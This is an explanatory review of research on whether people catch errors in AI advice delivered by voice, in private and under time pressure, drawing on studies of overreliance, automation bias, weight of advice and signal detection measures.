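# How real-time spoken AI advice affects people's ability to catch its errors under time pressure

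## What does it mean for an AI to advise someone by voice, in private and in the moment?

An in-ear assistant is an AI system that listens to a situation and speaks advice that only the wearer hears. A person might wear one while driving, negotiating, treating a patient or approving the actions of another automated system. *LlamaPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that whispers one to three words over a bone-conduction headset without being asked. Such a system is sometimes wrong, and the wearer may be the only person able to notice.

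Here, catching an error means noticing that a piece of advice is wrong and not acting on it. Most of what researchers know about this comes from studies of advice on a screen. No known experiment has tested whether people catch fewer errors when advice is at once spoken, private and timed to the moment of decision. The available evidence covers only parts of that combination.

### From hearing the advice to rejecting it

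A paramedic, for example, might be treating a patient with a drooping face, a common sign of stroke. The patient's daughter has mentioned tablets for diabetes. A hospital doctor on the radio asks whether the patient takes a blood thinner, because the answer affects which treatments are safe. At that moment the assistant in the paramedic's ear says "on anticoagulants", but the patient does not take a blood thinner.

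The scene is invented, but the error is real. Acosta, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Voice-guided Orchestrated Intelligence for Clinical Evaluation (VOICE)*, tested a voice system that led three volunteers without medical training through stroke assessments of ten simulated patients. In one case the system reported an anticoagulant after the volunteer mentioned a diabetes drug. In another it recorded arm weakness although the volunteer had said there was none. (That system ran on a phone, and its speech was not private.)

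To catch the mistake, the paramedic has to hear the advice over the doctor's voice and the noise of the room. She then has to remember it, since she can't look back at it, and compare it with her own evidence. Some of that evidence may be in view, such as a box of pills on the table, but some is also only a memory, such as what the daughter said two minutes ago. If she never asked about medication, she has nothing to compare the advice with, so she can't tell that it is wrong.

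Comparing advice with the evidence can also fail when the evidence is available. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, cite experiments in which people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information that contradicted it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

Suppose she does notice a mismatch. She still has to decide what it means, because she may have misheard the daughter, or the assistant may have picked up something she missed. Then she has to act, either by telling the doctor "no blood thinner" or by asking the daughter again to gain a few seconds. Either would be an override, a decision that departs from the AI's advice. If she starts to doubt the advice just after she has answered, the error has already got through. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division in its framework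 for human oversight, in which success depends on whether an error is detectable at all, whether the person can identify it, and whether the available interventions work.

### Four features that arrive together

AI advice spoken into a paramedic's ear differs from text on a monitor in four ways, each of which could plausibly make the advice easier or harder to check.

A listener cannot skim spoken advice or choose its pace, and the advice competes with other voices. But it leaves the eyes free, so a paramedic can keep watching the patient, who is her best source of evidence that the advice is wrong.

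The advice is also transient: once spoken, it is gone. Speech is usually transient, but a recording can be replayed, and text can be transient too, as when a notification vanishes after a second. Losing the exact wording makes a detailed claim harder to verify, though it may matter much less for a two-word message. But transience can also help, because a wrong suggestion that disappears doesn't stay on a display and influence the person each time they look at it.

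The advice also arrives at the moment of decision, often unasked. The person has little time to check it and may not yet have formed a view of her own. But the evidence is freshest at that moment. A paramedic who hears "left arm weak" while holding the patient's left arm can test the claim at once, unlike a doctor who reads the same words an hour later.

Finally, the advice is private, so no colleague can hear it and object. But privacy might equally make bad advice easier to reject, since the wearer can ignore it without contradicting anyone in front of others.

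Most studies vary only one of these features, and some vary two without separating their effects. An experiment that compares a recording played once with a page that stays on the screen changes both the modality (speech or text) and the transience, so either could explain a difference in the results. Researchers also can't simply add up the separate effects, because losing the exact words matters little if there is time to ask for them again, but much more if the doctor is waiting.

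### Reliance and automation bias

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives the definitions that most of this research shares. Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, which researchers can measure as the share of wrong advice that people follow. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which requires telling the two apart.

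All three describe what people do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. The paramedic may distrust her assistant and still repeat what it said because answering is quicker than checking, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect this.

Agreement with the AI is also a poor measure, because someone who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have been misled or may have been about to make that mistake anyway. To tell these cases apart, experimenters often ask people to answer alone, then show them the advice and ask again. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure. This is a sensible way to measure influence, but it means participants have already thought through an answer before they see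 the advice, and a person who hears advice in mid-sentence may not have.

Automation bias is one explanation for overreliance. Lyell and colleagues take it to mean the tendency to treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces commission errors, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

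Lyell and colleagues tested how wrong and missing alerts affected 120 medical students who prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. The students could open a drug reference at any time and had instructions to double-check the alerts against it. When the system wrongly warned against a safe drug, they left that drug out in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% without alerts. When the system failed to flag a dangerous prescription, they missed it in 77.8% of cases, compared with 49.1% without alerts.

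The second result matters for in-ear assistants because an assistant like the *LlamaPIE* prototype is silent most of the time, and a wearer may come to take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Error-catching, defined as rejecting wrong advice, does not include noticing a problem that the assistant failed to mention.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse the systems' output.

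### Why a count of followed errors is not enough

If we score error-catching by how much wrong advice a person follows, someone who rejects all advice gets a perfect score.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a Copenhagen trial of a model that listened to live emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The alerts came unasked during the call, though on a screen rather than by voice. In the group of 2,581 calls where dispatchers could see the alerts, 2,122 alerts (82%) were false. A dispatcher who ignored every alert would have followed no wrong advice, but the same group included 22 real cardiac arrests that the model flagged and the dispatchers did not recognise.

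Automated checkers can fail in the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check another model's restaurant recommendations, always showing them the evidence against each wrong one. The checkers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations. But as the account of how each recommendation was reached grew more detailed, the worst checker went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, a problem that could not be seen from how often it caught errors.

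Scoring how well a person judges advice requires two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong advice the person rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right advice the person rejects. The "alarm" is the person's suspicion of the advice, so rejecting a correct warning counts as a false alarm. Overreliance is 1 − H, and underreliance is F.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing such rates with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to detect errors from their readiness to report them. Each piece of advice gives the listener a faint or strong impression that it is wrong. Wrong advice tends to give a stronger impression than right advice, but some errors sound fine and some correct statements sound odd. On a graph, the impressions from right and wrong advice form two overlapping bell curves,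 and the listener rejects advice when the impression is stronger than a certain threshold.

Two numbers describe this picture. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. When d′ is zero, the person cannot tell wrong advice from right. The criterion, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Because rejection counts as the positive response, a high c means the person seldom rejects advice, and a negative c means they reject it readily.

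In the first experiment of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), people solving reasoning puzzles could consult a typed chatbot. They overrode its wrong answers 20.2% of the time (the hit rate) and its right answers 7.3% of the time (the false-alarm rate). The corresponding z-values are −0.83 and −1.45. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 0.62, and half their sum with the sign reversed gives a c of 1.14. Someone with these scores is poor at telling wrong answers from right ones and seldom rejects either. The typical wrong answer is 0.31 above the midpoint, well short of the 1.14 needed for rejection.

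Some invented cases show how the two numbers come apart:

| Case | Wrong advice rejected (H) | Right advice rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from Shaw and Nave | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Same sensitivity, neutral criterion | 62% | 38% | 0.62 | 0 |
| Rejects nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |
| Discriminates well | 80% | 7.3% | 2.30 | 0.31 |

The first two rows describe people who are equally good at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The one with the neutral criterion catches three times as many errors purely by being more suspicious, but also rejects more good advice. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI errs and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 10 pieces of advice in 100 are wrong, moving from the first row to the second catches about four more errors and discards about 27 more correct suggestions. That would be a bad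 trade for a shopping tip. The balance was quite different in Copenhagen, where Blomberg and colleagues estimated that obeying every alert would have raised the number of ambulances sent out by only 2.7%.

The figures from the chatbot experiment are approximate. They pool many people and puzzles, and because z is not linear, a d′ computed from pooled rates generally differs from the average of the individual values. They also cover only the trials in which people chose to consult the chatbot.

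People's criterion can shift without showing up in their overall accuracy. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, with different kinds of AI help or none. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence before saying that the theme was there. This was a criterion for judging the theme, not for accepting the advice. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was there, but their criterion was no different. If the same holds for advice through an earpiece, experience would not protect paramedics from this shift.

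Half hearing or half remembering a whisper should lower d′, because the wearer has poorer information to compare. Reluctance to keep a doctor waiting should raise c, because the wearer needs a stronger suspicion before speaking up. Asking people to be more sceptical could correct a criterion that is too high, but it would not help with words they did not hear.

People who are poor at telling good advice from bad can err towards rejecting it rather than following it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted the judgement that people had made, or would probably have made, without it, they rejected its advice 80% of the time when it was wrong and 66% of the time when it was right. On the convention used here, those rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about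 −0.63. (The paper counts following right advice as a "hit", which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.) These people were no better at telling good advice from bad than the chatbot users, but they erred towards rejection. The comparison is loose because the tasks and AI systems differed. Still, most people in Berger's analysis had to give up an answer of their own to follow the AI, whereas the chatbot users had gone looking for one.

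## How much weight do people give to advice, and does it matter that it comes from an AI?

People who already have an answer usually move only part of the way towards advice that contradicts it. Psychologists call this advice discounting, which means giving advice less weight than one's own first judgment. Even people who discount advice can move too far towards it when it is wrong.

### How researchers measure the influence of advice

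In the standard experiment, a person estimates some quantity, receives another estimate as advice, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is how far the person moves towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the advice and the first estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, learns that another person guessed 140, and settles on 112. They have moved 12 out of a possible 40, so the weight they gave the advice is 0.3. Ignoring the advice would score 0, and adopting it fully would score 1.

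*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives the example of a student who guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then sees another student's guess of 1830. The midpoint is about 1868, and the canal opened in 1869. Averaging works well here because one guess was too late and the other too early. Errors often cancel out like this, so when two people are about equally accurate, the best policy is to give their estimates equal weight. Researchers therefore treat a weight on advice below 0.5 as discounting. The 30 students in Yaniv's first study gave advice an average weight of 0.27, even though they earned a bonus for accuracy. At that weight, the student in the example would have moved only to 1885.

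In an early study, *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained people on a task and then offered them advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reports that the task was to estimate the number of infected cattle in Britain from a map, and that the weight of advice mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.3. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) also found that people discounted advice relative to their own opinion.

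*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) gives the best available average. It combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found a mean weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice. The true figure may be lower, because the pattern of results suggested that studies finding low weights were missing. People moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

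Although the average is 0.39, a typical person doesn't necessarily move 39% of the way towards the advice. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but people often simply chose either their own estimate or the adviser's, and in some studies they declined the advice more often than they compromised. This matters for in-ear assistants because a lot of spoken advice leaves no room for compromise. If an assistant says that a patient takes a blood thinner, for example, the paramedic can't settle on an answer between yes and no.

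### Why people favour their own first judgment

People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's. Yaniv argues that people weigh opinions by the evidence that comes to mind, and more comes to mind for their own view. This fits his finding that students who knew more discounted advice more. People may also overrate their own ability, or they may anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little from it.

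Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested the first explanation in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers next to another person's and could revise. For one or two countries, the researchers secretly presented the participant's real answer as the other person's advice and labelled a different number as the participant's own. If people favour the answer they had reasons for, they should have preferred the supposed advice. Most participants didn't notice the swap, and they stayed closer to the number they believed was theirs, giving their real answer an average weight of 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.26 in the second.

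Participants might still have invented reasons for the wrong number on the spot. That takes time, so the researchers asked another 50 people to answer as quickly as possible. The weight on swapped questions was 0.22, no higher than before, which suggests that discounting is an immediate reaction. The time pressure was mild, though, because these participants had no deadline and took an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 6.3 in the earlier experiment.

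The other two explanations also look incomplete. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier work by Soll and Mannes in which people did overrate themselves, but still discounted advice after the analysis allowed for this. Anchors usually have only brief effects, whereas people discount advice even after doing several other tasks in between. (The swap doesn't rule anchoring out, since a number labelled as one's own could serve as an anchor too.)

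Trouche and colleagues suggest that people are cautious by default about what others tell them, because others' interests may differ from theirs, and that trust or a good argument can overcome this caution. The experiments in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* fit this view. People discounted advice less when they were less confident in their own estimate and when they trusted the adviser more. If the same holds for an in-ear assistant, wearers would be easiest to mislead when they are unsure of their own judgment and trust the system.

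People may also accept advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer found that even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. They also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as a wish to share responsibility for any mistake. It is less clear whether either motive applies when the advice comes from a machine.

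### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Studies of advice from machines seem to contradict each other. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *The Role of Decision Context and Cognitive Reflection in AI Advice Acceptance* (Sigmund, 2025) summarises their experiments as showing that people who had seen an algorithm err preferred human judgment even when the algorithm's mistakes were smaller and less frequent. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) described the opposite, algorithm appreciation. Their participants relied more on advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a person. Pálfi and colleagues put the weight of the algorithmic advice at 0.35 to 0.45 in a series of these experiments, but at only 0.15 to 0.30 among national security professionals.

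These findings are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail, while Logg's had only been told where the advice came from. Something similar happens with human advisers. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form opinions of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. So the weight users give an assistant's advice depends a great deal on whether they find out about its errors. A paramedic who passes on a wrong statement from the assistant and then hands over the patient may never hear that it was wrong, and so have no reason to think less of the assistant.

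Most of these studies used students or tasks of little importance. Pálfi and colleagues instead asked 157 general practitioners to estimate the risk of bowel cancer in 20 fictional patients, before and after seeing a validated risk calculator's estimate. On average, the doctors gave the calculator's estimate a weight of 0.54, one of the highest in the literature. They ignored the calculator in 29% of responses, adopted its figure in 27%, and settled near the midpoint between the two estimates in only 12%. Doctors who were less certain of their first estimate moved further from it. The researchers planted no errors in the calculator's advice, so the experiment didn't test whether doctors would catch them.

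Recent studies of newer AI systems have not settled how much weight people give AI advice. Sigmund gave people AI-generated advice after they had made a financial decision and a travel decision, and most kept their original choices. But chatbot users in Shaw and Nave's 2026 experiment followed about four in five of the wrong answers they received. In *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, Introzzi (2025) found that advice from a model that handles both text and images made people's judgments more accurate, but on average no more accurate than those of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

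### How people can discount advice and still rely on it too much

Researchers measure discounting and overreliance against different standards, so the two are not opposites. Discounting means giving advice less weight than an equally good adviser deserves. Overreliance means giving any weight to advice that is wrong.

The person who moved from 100 coins to 112 gave the advice a weight of 0.3, whether or not the advice was right. If the jar holds 140, they discounted good advice and are still 28 coins short. If it holds 100, their first estimate was right and following the advice introduced an error of 12 coins.

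The same thing happens when people have to choose between their own answer and the AI's. Imagine 100 cases in which a person and an AI disagree. The person is right in 60, the AI is right in 20, and both are wrong in 20. Someone who switches to the AI's answer 30% of the time, regardless of who is right, gives up 18 correct answers and gains 6. They keep their own answer in most cases but still end up with 12 fewer correct answers than if they had never seen the advice.

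Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, found this kind of loss in an experiment with GPT-4. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. They guessed which one, then saw the AI's guess and could switch. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. When participants did not know how accurate the AI was, seeing guesses that were right only 20% of the time pulled their accuracy significantly below what they had achieved alone. Telling them the AI's accuracy prevented the drop. The researchers attributed the drop to participants overestimating the AI's ability to detect lies.

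These participants had all committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so a first judgment is not enough to prevent overreliance. (An adviser that is right only 20% of the time does worse than random guessing among three contestants, so this was a severe test.)

In signal detection terms, discounting advice reflects a person's criterion. Sensitivity would show up as a difference between the weights they give to good and bad advice, which an overall average hides. There is some evidence of such a difference. Pálfi and colleagues report that in one of Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments, where people could learn from feedback, those with a poor adviser gave the advice a weight of 0.26 and those with a good one 0.52. But this shows that people can tell a good adviser from a bad one. It is harder to spot the occasional error from an adviser that is usually right, as the wearer of an in-ear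 assistant must do.

Yaniv found that students gave advice less weight the further it was from their first estimate, so people should be better protected against absurd errors than plausible ones. The general practitioners discounted distant advice much less. The further the calculator's estimate was from their own, the more they moved towards it, though the increase slowed slightly when the gap was large. That is sensible when the calculator is accurate, but it would be harmful if it had misread the patient's record.

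### When there is no first judgment

All of this assumes that the person had an answer before the advice arrived. Without a first estimate, the weight of advice is undefined. We therefore can't infer from a low average weight in the standard experiment that people would rely little on advice they hear while still working out what is going on.

In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) examined how people use others' guesses when they cannot form an opinion of their own. They asked 67 students to estimate the calories in various foods. Half knew what the food was and gave their own estimate before seeing five other people's guesses. The rest saw six guesses about an unnamed food. Students who knew the food kept their first estimate in 52.5% of cases, while the others adopted the first guess on their list in only 12.3%. The students who didn't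 know the food weighed the guesses more evenly, and their average error was smaller, at 66 calories compared with 76.

Having no opinion helped these students because they had six independent guesses whose errors partly cancelled out. Someone wearing an earpiece hears only one suggestion and has nothing to average it with if it is wrong.

In a second study in the same paper, nobody gave a first estimate, but students who knew the name of the food still did worse, by almost the same margin. Apparently they had formed an opinion just by reading the question, so people who receive advice early may already have a view of their own. A paramedic looking at a patient may likewise have an unspoken view and could compare an assistant's advice with it.

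Experiments that vary whether people see advice before or after making their own judgment have had mixed results. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) found in *Pushing away from representative advice* that people who saw advice first tended to move away from it when it was good, but that very bad advice still misled them more than it misled people who had judged first. Introzzi found that people relied on an AI to a similar degree in either order.

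### Does this apply to spoken advice?

Almost all of this research used written advice. Bailey and colleagues examined twelve factors that might affect how much weight people give to advice, including age, payment and the number of advisers, but not whether people heard the advice or read it. Whether people find a recommendation more convincing when they hear it is a separate question.

The usual procedure also keeps both the person's first judgment and the advice in view. Yaniv's students saw their own first estimate on the screen beside the adviser's, and the general practitioners saw a reminder of their earlier answers next to the calculator's figure. A paramedic with an earpiece has to remember both. She has less to compare with the advice if she forgets what she thought before the assistant spoke, and if she forgets the advice, it may influence her less, whether or not it was right.

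## Does time pressure make people follow wrong AI advice more often?

Time pressure made people follow wrong AI advice more often in some experiments but not in others. The increase was clearest when the advice appeared automatically, before people had answered for themselves. There was no clear increase when people had to ask for the advice. All of these experiments showed the advice on a screen.

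Time pressure could make people follow wrong AI advice more often or less often. Someone in a hurry has less time to check advice. A paramedic who has to answer a doctor within two seconds, for example, can't search the patient's bag for pills. Stress also reduces alertness and working memory. People's own judgment tends to get worse under pressure, which gives them a good reason to rely on the AI. But absorbing advice and weighing it against one's own view also takes time, so people in a hurry may ignore it and keep their first answer.

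### Advice that appears before people answer

The best evidence that time pressure makes people follow wrong AI advice more often comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). Participants played doctors choosing one of five medicines for each sick alien. Every alien had a list of symptoms and its own treatment rules. One alien, for example, had brain fog, which under one rule meant it also had low blood pressure. Under another rule, low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. The screen showed everything participants needed to check the AI's advice.

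The best medicine scored 1, a valid but weaker one scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a weaker one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its average score was 0.70. It gave a short reason for each recommendation.

The researchers counted overreliance whenever the AI recommended a wrong or weaker medicine and the participant gave the same answer. This measure covers more than following wrong advice, because half of these recommendations were for valid but weaker medicines. A participant could confirm that such a medicine worked without looking for a better one.

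In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw no timer. Others saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. It turned orange and then red as the time ran out, but they could still answer after that. Some people had no AI, some saw the AI's advice along with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving a first answer, and some got a random mix of all three.

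| Help from the AI | Overreliance without timer | Overreliance with timer | Seconds per puzzle (without, with) | Average score (without, with) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 86, 44 | 0.66, 0.51 |
| Advice first | 0.41 | 0.59 | 76, 41 | 0.77, 0.74 |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.36 | 0.44 | 79, 55 | 0.79, 0.76 |
| Random mix | 0.50 | 0.44 | 76, 54 | 0.73, 0.73 |

When people saw the AI's advice before answering, overreliance rose from 0.41 without time pressure to 0.59 with it (p = 0.008). When they had to answer first, the rates were 0.36 without time pressure and 0.44 with it. The difference between the two groups was significant only under time pressure.

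This suggests that a first answer gives people some protection when they are in a hurry. But the standard errors on these rates are 0.04 to 0.05, so the difference between an increase of 0.18 and one of 0.08 could be due to chance.

The extra reliance also did little damage to people's scores. At the average speeds in the table, someone who saw the advice first and had a timer would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, while someone who had to answer first would finish about 22 puzzles and score about 17. So accepting the AI's advice quickly was a good strategy in this game. It wouldn't be for a paramedic, who can't make up for a dangerous answer about one patient by getting to the next one sooner.

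The group with a random mix is relevant to in-ear assistants that seldom speak. Without timers, people in this group overrelied on advice that came first more than people who always received advice first (p = 0.001). Earlier research had found the same pattern and named it the scarcity effect. The effect disappeared under time pressure, perhaps because people in a hurry were already relying heavily on the AI.

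People who overrelied on the AI in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, with or without a timer. The half of participants who overrelied least scored higher than both the AI alone and people without an AI, while the other half generally did not. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, people prone to overreliance scored 55% when they saw the AI's advice before answering and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it.

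### Habits that outlast the pressure

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues did not find a reliable increase in overreliance under time pressure. The 159 participants worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. When advice came first, overreliance was 0.51 without a timer and 0.56 with one (p = 0.13).

The design may have hidden an effect of time pressure. After a timed shift, people behaved much the same in the next untimed one and still answered quickly, so the untimed shifts included a lot of hurried behaviour. The researchers therefore gave each person only one condition in the later experiment.

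This carry-over matters because people who learn to accept advice quickly during emergencies might continue to do so when they have time to check. But the experiment covered only one session, so we don't know whether such a habit would last until the next day.

### Advice that people have to ask for

Shaw and Nave found a different pattern with their optional chatbot. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. When participants consulted the chatbot, it gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

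The first experiment had 359 participants and no time limit. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to one solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, even though they opened it on only about half of the puzzles. Their average confidence was also higher, at 77% compared with 65% for people without a chatbot.

In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no time limit. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one randomly placed puzzle, which measured how well they did alone.

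| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed, after opening the chatbot | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Right advice followed, after opening the chatbot | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Approximate d′ | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Puzzles solved by frequent users when the chatbot was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

People under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often, but they did follow right advice less often. However, the difference between pressure's effects on wrong and right advice was not significant (p = 0.102).

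Sensitivity, d′, was close to zero without a time limit and slightly negative with one, so people in a hurry followed wrong advice a little more readily than right advice. The likely reason is that the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, since people would be unlikely to detect errors and then prefer them. Someone who opened the chatbot, ran short of time and typed their own first thought would often match the wrong advice and rarely the right advice. The experiment would count the match or mismatch as a response to the AI, even if the person had barely read its answer.

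Unfinished puzzles may also make the measured rates of following advice under time pressure too low. Shaw and Nave scored these puzzles as incorrect, but it is unclear from the paper's main text whether they also counted them as cases where people didn't follow the advice. Suppose they did, and people ran out of time on 10% of the puzzles where they had received wrong advice. People would then have followed the wrong advice on about 80% of the puzzles they answered, instead of 72.3%.

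The paper's pooled analysis of all its experiments gives some reason to suspect this. Under time pressure, people who received wrong advice rejected it and solved the puzzle 6.2% of the time, rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 13.8% of the time, and followed it the remaining 80.0% of the time. Only one experiment had a time limit, so this 80.0% and the 72.3% should describe the same cases. One possible explanation for the gap is that the paper excluded unfinished puzzles from only one figure.

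In the pooled analysis, time pressure also roughly tripled the odds of following wrong advice (p = 0.044), with a wide confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88. These odds compare following the advice with rejecting it and finding the right answer, so they would also rise if people under time pressure rejected the advice just as often but solved the puzzle less often.

The fall in accuracy is much clearer. Among people who opened the chatbot at least twice, the share of puzzles they solved when it was wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1% under time pressure. But accuracy without the chatbot also fell, from 46.9% to 32.6%, and there was no sign that time pressure reduced accuracy more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. So accuracy was as low as 12.1% both because people followed wrong advice and because they were worse at solving puzzles in a hurry.

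Whether rejecting wrong advice is enough to avoid an error depends on the decision. A paramedic who rejects a false claim that the patient takes a blood thinner has avoided the error, because the only alternative is that the patient doesn't take one. But if the assistant suggests a wrong dose, she also has to work out the right one.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference between these experiments is probably how people got the advice. In the alien puzzles, it appeared automatically, and accepting it was the quickest way to finish. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chatbot, ask a question and read the reply within 30 seconds. People under time pressure opened it slightly less often, on 49.9% of puzzles compared with 53.9% without time pressure.

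The outcome measures also differ. Swaroop and colleagues counted agreement on every puzzle where the AI's advice was wrong or second-best. Shaw and Nave's follow rates cover only cases where people chose to consult the chatbot, and those people were probably more willing to believe it. Multiplying how often people opened the chatbot by how often they then followed wrong advice gives a rough overall rate of 40% without a time limit and 36% with one, so the choice of measure alone doesn't explain why Shaw and Nave found no increase.

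Both results are harder to interpret because people who are rushing make more mistakes on their own, and some of these will happen to match the AI's. Part of the increase in overreliance in the alien puzzles could therefore be coincidence. It probably isn't all coincidence, because overreliance rose less among people who answered before seeing the advice, even though they were also in a hurry.

An in-ear assistant that speaks without being asked is closer to the alien puzzles in which the advice came first. The wearer gets the advice without doing anything, and repeating it is quicker than checking it. An assistant that waits for a question is closer to the chatbot. The resemblance is limited because the aliens' symptoms, the rules and the AI's advice stayed on the screen for people to reread.

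### Whether the hurry comes before or after the advice

In experiments by Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), people answered a problem, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then reconsider. The experiments separately varied how much time people had before and after seeing the recommendation. According to Swaroop and colleagues, giving people less time to study the problem did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, and giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less.

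This fits the results from the alien puzzles if people in a hurry tend to keep whichever answer they already have. That answer is often the AI's when its advice comes first, but it is their own when they have already answered, and changing it takes effort. A paramedic who has begun to say "no blood thinner" when her assistant contradicts her may finish the sentence anyway. That would protect her if the assistant is wrong, but it would also stop the assistant from correcting her if she is wrong.

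Swaroop and colleagues attribute their result to anchoring, in which people start from the AI's recommendation and gradually move away from it, but stop too soon when time is short. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues formalized this explanation in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* and found no evidence for the gradual adjustment it assumes. Anchoring may still occur for other reasons. The increase in overreliance doesn't depend on gradual adjustment, since people with no time to check a recommendation may just accept it.

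Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't always protect people from its errors, however. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Haduong and Smith asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People judged each review, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was right half of the time. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw the words that had influenced it, and a third saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. The researchers had told ChatGPT only to justify the verdict, so its explanation could be just as fluent when the verdict was wrong.

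Each person judged some reviews under ordinary conditions, with a $0.50 bonus for a correct answer. For other reviews, they got the bonus only if they also answered within 30 seconds. In the group given ChatGPT's explanations, the time limit made people significantly less likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it (corrected p = 0.009). It also made them less likely to accept the AI's correction when their first answer was wrong (corrected p = 0.028). The group that saw highlighted words also got worse on both measures, but not significantly.

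In Haduong and Smith's study, people under time pressure followed the AI's wrong advice more often and accepted its corrections less often, so they seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. If they had only become more willing to follow the AI, they should have accepted more of its corrections too. Haduong and Smith conclude that people under time pressure relied more on the AI, and one participant did report just going along with it on the timed reviews.

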